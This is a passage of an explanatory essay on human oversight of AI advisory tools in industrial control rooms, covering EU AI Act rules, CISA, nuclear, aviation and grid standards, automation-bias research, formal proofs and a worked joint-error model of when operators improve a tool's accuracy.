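Awareness of automation bias may not help much either. The AutoCAMS students were warned to check every diagnosis, and many still followed the wrong one. In *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law focuses on the developer and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also discuss how hard it would be for a court or regulator to enforce a duty to make someone aware.

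*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways to check compliance. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that overseers have received training and been told about automation bias, and that there is a stop button. With an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect its errors and override them correctly. The checklist costs little, but oversight that doesn't work may pass. The test provides evidence of whether oversight works, but it takes expertise and money, and its results may not carry over to another workplace.

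Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists and tests, for example by requiring a test when the checklist gives no clear answer. For control rooms, it might be better to choose the method based on the danger involved. A checklist could be enough for a tool that helps to schedule maintenance, while a tool that diagnoses a loss of cooling should be tested with crews in a simulator. Technical standards could settle this, but they are late. In December 2025, Spain's AI agency, AESIA (2025), noted that the European standard covering human oversight was still in development.

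Article 14 also doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which became law in July, postponed it from August 2026. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A power company that installs a tool in 2026 and doesn't change its design may therefore never have to meet Article 14 for that tool.

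Many operators' tools may fall outside the article. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists the infrastructure covered as critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, which leaves out chemical works. To count as high-risk, the AI must also be a "safety component", one of several conditions in the Commission's draft guidelines, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

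Under the new regulation, a component is a safety component if its developer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The regulation's introduction excludes systems intended solely for "user assistance", which could describe a lot of software that advises operators. A component also qualifies if its failure endangers people or property. A tool whose advice leads a crew to ignore a real loss of cooling might well meet this second definition, whatever its developer calls it, but the developer could reply that the crew makes the decision and the plant has its own protection. How regulators resolve this will probably matter more to control rooms than the wording of Article 14.

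A more general duty already applies. Organisations that develop or use AI must take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy". The same EU regulation makes clear that they don't have to guarantee any particular level of it, so again they don't have to prove that anyone has learned something.

### The guidance from CISA and its partners

In the United States, the closest equivalent for industry in general is a voluntary document, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it with partner agencies in the US and six other countries. "Operational technology" means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment.

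The guidance warns, quite accurately, that people who depend on AI may miss safety-related information when the AI misses it, and may lose the skills to run equipment without it. It recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature, voltage or their own senses. It also advises owners to set thresholds at which the plant goes back to systems without AI, and to require vendors to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice. It concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

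CISA also tells owners to find out how many false alarms to expect compared with true ones. Even a highly accurate tool can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a tool checks a pump every hour, the pump has a fault in 1 hour out of 1,000, and the tool is right 99% of the time whether or not there is a fault. In 100,000 hours, it will correctly report about 99 of the 100 faults but also raise about 999 false alarms. Only about 9% of its alarms will be real, so operators will have good reason to start ignoring them.

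However, the advice on testing covers only the AI system. Owners should try the system on test equipment first, then on more realistic equipment, and only then in production. The advice doesn't include measuring how operators perform when the system is wrong. In a worked example, a company judges a maintenance tool by whether it reduces downtime by 25%, lowers maintenance costs by 15% and improves equipment effectiveness by 10%. None of these measures would show whether the maintenance staff still knew how to recognise a failing generator.

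The guidance calls for a human in the loop and claims this "maintains human training". That seems optimistic, because a person who approves recommendations all day gets practice in approving them, which may be quite different from practice in diagnosis.

### Nuclear plants, aircraft and electricity grids

US nuclear regulation comes closest to requiring evidence that operators understand the system. Watkins and colleagues cite a federal regulation that requires "state-of-the-art" human factors work in control room design. NUREG-0711, the NRC's guide for its reviewers, describes what that involves. Before a new control room goes into service, trained crews should work through realistic simulator scenarios, including some with failed or degraded instruments and controls. Under the guide, reviewers should look at the crews' situation awareness and workload as well as the state of the plant,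 so showing that the control room will be staffed is not enough.

A similar review of an AI tool could cover most of the test plan above, as long as the scenarios included plausible wrong guidance from a tool that was otherwise working. But the review covers control room design, and most AI at US plants has been introduced as document search. Bye says that a system that searches records of past events raises few concerns when engineers use it at their desks, but argues that if it is connected to the control room to advise operators during an event, it should face the same scrutiny as any other control-room adviser. Bye also asks of human oversight in general, "Can there be human oversight without human insight?", and recommends testing people and AI together in simulated conditions before AI is used to advise operators during events.

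For aircraft, the AI Act mostly defers to aviation law. Article 14 does not apply to them directly, but the European Commission must now take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) already requires, under CS 25.1302, that crew equipment in large aeroplanes behave predictably and unambiguously, allow the crew to intervene, and make them aware of the effects of their actions where safety depends on it. Manufacturers can demonstrate compliance partly through simulator trials with pilots. In November 2025, EASA also proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which cover human factors.

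EASA requires manufacturers to show that a trained crew can use the equipment safely, which demands much more than having a pilot present. The requirement sets no limit on how many pilots may follow wrong guidance. It also assesses the design when it is new, so it can't detect whether pilots lose skill years later.

Grid operators in the United States and much of Canada work under North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) standards that focus on the person. Operators of the high-voltage grid must hold a NERC certificate, earned by passing an exam. Under the training standard PER-005-2, their employer must also verify at least once that they can perform each real-time task it has identified as important for reliability. The employer has six months to verify that they can perform any new or changed task. Some companies must also provide emergency training with a simulator or similar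 technology.

This is evidence of competence, and a utility that introduced an AI tool could reasonably treat the tool as a change to the task. But the standard covers whether operators can do the task, not whether they can tell when a tool is misleading them, and it doesn't require them to do the task without the tool. An operator who could relieve an overloaded line only by following the tool's recommendation might pass.

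## Is operator understanding still needed if the tool is usually right?

Operators who depend on a tool's recommendations to do their job will do well as long as the recommendations are right. If the tool is right 99 times out of 100, a sceptic could argue that plants should stop paying to teach operators how the system works, because operators mostly use that understanding to second-guess recommendations that are better than their own judgement.

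### The case for leaving it to the tool

A sceptic could start with experiments in which people and AI work together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. People with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when the person was better than the AI, but did considerably worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

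Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In a bird identification task with the same design, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI's advice 90%. People must therefore have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement.

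Most of the AI in those experiments is now obsolete, but the pattern has lasted. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract data. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). AI alone also clearly outperformed people alone on decision-making tasks, and diagnosis is such a task.

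These averages don't show that operators would make a good tool worse, because the experiments varied enormously and many participants were not experts. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall loss among studies from 2022 and 2023. Some combinations of people and AI also do better than either alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI models. Groups that included both were the most accurate, because people and models made different errors. But a group can cancel out errors only if its members judge separately, and an operator usually sees the tool's diagnosis before making their own.

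### Proof in place of human checking

The sceptic can also argue that some checks don't need a person. With a machine-checked proof, an engineer writes a specification, which states precisely what a program must do. An AI model writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and a separate program checks every step and rejects invalid ones, so nobody has to read the proof or trust the AI that wrote it.

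Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, the company's AI model, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Such proofs used to take experts years, but these took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They establish that each of 239 test programs will finish without a crash or memory error on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. A human tester could try only a tiny fraction of those inputs.

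In a plant, a proof of this kind might establish that a tool can never recommend a nitrogen flow outside the approved range, or that the protection software always trips the turbine when the trip conditions are met. Operators would then have no reason to check either.

However, a proof covers only what is in its specification, so the 239 proofs don't rule out other bugs in the libraries. They also depend on a model of the computer that runs the software, and such models can be wrong. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes an AI-written proof about xv6, a small operating system. The project uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the processor model that the proof relied on.

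A chemical plant is much harder to model than a processor. Suppose an AI proves that a reactor's protection software meets its specification, which is to cut the supply of chemicals within five seconds if the measured flow of cooling water falls below 40 cubic metres an hour. If engineers later extended a bypass pipe so that it went around the cooler, opening the bypass could restore a normal flow reading even though the cooler was blocked. The proof would still hold, but the software would not cut the supply and the reactor would overheat.

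Checking the proof would not reveal this mistake, because it lies in the assumption that normal flow through the meter means the reactor is getting cool water. In *Communications of the ACM*, the software engineer Michael Jackson writes that programs that monitor and partly control the physical world are a particular challenge. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. Their company sells verification services, but research projects have divided the work in the same way. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), AI agents wrote the proofs for part of a decompression library, while people kept authority over the models and specifications.

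A proof about software also can't show whether a valve is stuck or its position sensor is frozen, so someone or something still has to look for other evidence. Engineers can do much of the work of fitting specifications to the plant before the software goes into service, but operators are often the first to see that the plant no longer behaves as the engineers assumed.

### When an operator reduces errors

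Whether an operator improves on the tool depends on three quantities. Let e be the probability that the tool's guidance is wrong, d the share of its errors that the operator catches, and r the share of its correct guidance that the operator wrongly overrides. The probability that the operator and tool together get it wrong is then

joint error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)r

The first term covers errors that the operator misses, and the second covers errors that the operator introduces. The formula is generous to operators because it assumes that they find the right answer whenever they catch an error. The figures below are illustrative:

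| Tool's error rate (e) | Errors caught (d) | Correct guidance overridden (r) | Joint error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 1% | 1.49% |
| 5% | 50% | 1% | 3.45% |
| 5% | 10% | 1% | 5.45% |

The same operator who improves a fairly good tool's results makes a very good tool's results worse. If the operator caught only a tenth of the errors, even the fairly good tool would do better alone.

An operator reduces errors only if e × d is greater than (1 − e) × r, where e is the tool's error rate, d is the share of its errors that the operator catches, and r is the share of its correct diagnoses that the operator overrides. If the tool is wrong 1% of the time, d must be more than 99 times r. If the tool is wrong once in 1,000 diagnoses, an operator who catches half of its errors still adds errors overall by overriding more than about one correct diagnosis in 2,000.

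Few people can judge this well. That would require a d′ of about 3.3. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the members of the public who checked an AI's answers against a full article had a d′ of about 2. On the usual assumptions of signal detection, someone with a d′ of 2 could lower a 1% error rate only to about 0.95%, even with the best possible criterion, which would be to accept nearly everything.

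Operators may also catch a smaller share of errors as the tool improves. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which recruiters with high-quality AI assessed résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. Suppose a tool's error rate falls from 5% to 4%, but operators relax and the share of its errors they catch (d) falls from 50% to 10%. If they still wrongly override 1% of its correct outputs (r), the joint error rises from 3.45% to 4.56%. The same source cites a study in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI misread the mammograms. This suggests that d is between 20% and 45% for trained professionals. Experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

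The sceptic's conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because a plant can also change r. Suppose operators may override the tool only after finding a separate reading that contradicts it. They might then catch 40% of its errors and wrongly override 0.2% of its correct guidance. If the tool is wrong 1% of the time, the joint error would be 0.8%, lower than the tool's alone. Nobody has measured these values for a control room, so the example shows only that the rules for overriding matter as much as the operator's vigilance.

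Some errors also do more harm than others. In the first row of the table, the operator increases the number of errors but still reduces the total harm if a missed error is more than about twice as harmful as a wrongful override. This could easily be true of the low-flow alarm. If the tool correctly diagnoses a faulty meter and the operator cuts the supply of chemicals anyway, the plant loses some production. But the reactor may overheat if the operator believes the tool when that diagnosis is wrong.

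However, wrongly overriding automation can do more harm than wrongly trusting it. At Three Mile Island, emergency pumps started automatically to supply the reactor with water, but the operators cut the flow back. The outcome would have been much better if they had left the pumps alone.

### Unfamiliar faults, false sensors and outages

A tool with a low average error rate can still often be wrong about faults its builders didn't prepare it for. Suppose a tool makes 10,000 diagnoses, 9,600 of familiar faults and 400 of unfamiliar ones, and misdiagnoses 0.5% of the familiar faults and 30% of the unfamiliar ones. It makes 48 + 120 = 168 errors, an overall error rate of less than 2%.

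An operator with a d of 50% and an r of 1% who questioned every diagnosis would raise the total to about 182. Questioning only the diagnoses of unfamiliar faults would lower it to about 111. The operator's questions would therefore reduce the total for the 4% of diagnoses that involve unfamiliar faults and increase it for the rest.

This assumes, with far from certain grounds, that operators can recognise an unfamiliar fault and still catch half of the tool's errors about it. *Confirmation bias* cites work by Liu and colleagues, who tested people working with AI on cases unlike those the AI had learned from. On three difficult tasks, the people and AI together did no better than the AI alone. Wrong advice also hurt Sarter and Schroeder's pilots more when the type of icing was unfamiliar. The best contrary evidence comes from the licensed operators at Halden, who handled unanticipated faults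 better before the first alarm when they had ecological displays. That supports giving operators better evidence, but it doesn't show that experienced people are generally good at handling the unexpected.

A false sensor reading can make both the tool and the display wrong. Operators who know how the plant should respond may notice that the reading doesn't fit, as the crew in the Idaho experiment did, but a tool with the same evidence could also compare the reading with the expected response. The operators' advantage is evidence that the tool lacks, such as a colleague's report that a pipe is hot.

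The tool may also be unavailable. Suppose this happens for 1% of faults, and that operators working alone mishandle 10% of faults if they have kept in practice and 60% if they haven't. Practice then lowers the overall error rate by 0.01 × 0.5, or half a percentage point. This is about as much as the operator's interference raised it in the first row of the table. The benefit could be larger in reality, because a power failure or cyber-attack that disables the tool may also disturb the plant.

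This reply to the sceptic seems the strongest of the three because operators' judgement need only be much better than nothing, not better than the tool's. Operators can also practise in a simulator, without overriding a good tool on ordinary shifts. So even if they should seldom override a very reliable tool, as the sceptic says, they may still need to understand the plant.

### Setting goals and answering for the outcome

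Even if a tool never misdiagnosed a fault, someone would still have to decide what it should aim for. Whether to give up $15,000 of production to avoid a 2% risk of an accident depends on how bad the accident would be and whom it would affect. Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that people must define an AI system's goals and keep final authority over critical decisions. In their view, meaningful human control combines understanding, the ability to intervene, and responsibility that others can trace to a person.

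They would let AI decide routine matters alone, but only support human decisions in high-risk work such as surgery. The joint-error calculation shows that if surgeons or operators make a very good tool worse, always giving them the last word could cause harm where harm matters most. People could instead set the goals and limits in advance, when they have time to think, and intervene in individual cases only on specified grounds.

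Accountability also doesn't have to rest with the operator on shift. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, note that handing technical judgement to an AI doesn't settle who should set its goals or answer for the consequences. They cite Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person with too little control over a machine is blamed when it fails. A company puts operators in that position, which Woods described in 1985, when it expects them to follow its tool without the knowledge or authority to do otherwise. The company could instead give operators real authority and the training to use it, or accept the responsibility itself. If it accepts the responsibility, somebody still has to understand the plant, but that could be the engineers and managers who approved the tool.

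Zhu, Lu and Ding mainly argue that understanding would have value even if human checks no longer improved a result. In their account, understanding helps people work out what they want, act effectively (which includes finding and correcting faults), and govern shared choices, and it is also worth having for its own sake. Only effective action depends on people being able to improve the tool's results. A tool can't serve the other three purposes just by being right, because an AI's discovery doesn't by itself increase anyone's understanding.

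One of their cases concerns an energy-storage material. Automated tests have already shown that it works within a certain operating range, and further human checks wouldn't change the decision to use it. But two explanations of why it degrades fit the records equally well, and the scientists want to find an observation that would distinguish them, even though operation can continue either way. In their other case, a community compares energy projects using AI forecasts that are good enough for the purpose. People who at first want as much energy as possible may decide, after exploring the alternatives, that they care more about preserving land.

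Zhu, Lu and Ding invented both cases to illustrate their designs. They judged the designs themselves and did not measure anyone's understanding. The cases make it plausible that people have reasons to understand a system other than catching its errors, but they give less support to the idea that control-room operators should understand it deeply. Curiosity is a good reason to let an operator study the turbine, but hardly a reason to require it, and the community's decision about land is for residents and their representatives to make. Understanding also takes time and money, as the researchers acknowledge.

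### How much understanding is enough?

The operators in the energy case need to apply the approved limits and recognise when an observation calls for a specialist, but they don't need to know which explanation of the degradation is right. This suggests a middle position, in which operators understand the system's limits and safe fallback states but not every mechanism.

For the low-flow alarm, an operator would need to know how hot the reactor may get and how long it takes to get there. They would also need to know that reducing the supply of chemicals is safe whichever fault has occurred, and that the reactor's temperature shows whether the reduction is working. They could leave to the tool the exact relationship between the pump's pressure and flow, and most of the thousands of blocks of control logic. If the temperature kept rising, they would shut the reactor down and call an engineer,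 whatever the tool advised.

A plant could test this with a simulated fault that isn't on the tool's list. Zhu, Lu and Ding propose asking operators to interpret an unfamiliar condition using approved records, identify the relevant limit and justify calling in a specialist. Testers could also ask which reading would show that the fallback had failed. These tasks are much less demanding than diagnosing the fault, and they better match what many operators would have to do.

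But limits can mislead people who don't know the reasons for them. According to the President's Commission, the training of the Three Mile Island operators had stressed that they must not let the tank that regulates the reactor's pressure fill completely with water. They cut back the emergency cooling largely to respect that limit. With the relief valve stuck open, a high level in the tank no longer meant that the reactor had plenty of water. To recognise this, they needed to understand at least how the level in the tank was connected to the amount of water around the core.

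Operators should therefore know enough about each limit to recognise when the reading they check against it could be wrong. For the reactor's cooling system, they should know where the bypass rejoins the main pipe. They probably don't need to know how the pump's bearings wear, since a worn bearing doesn't change what the temperature reading means.

How much operators need to understand depends on whether the system has a safe state and how long it can stay there. An operator who can stop a chemical reactor and keep it cool for hours has time to call someone who understands the mechanisms, provided the plant still employs such a person and they have stayed in practice. A grid operator can't simply switch off a region while an engineer drives in, and an aircraft with ice on its tail can't stop in the air. Operators of such systems need to have more of the diagnostic knowledge themselves, however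 good their tools are.
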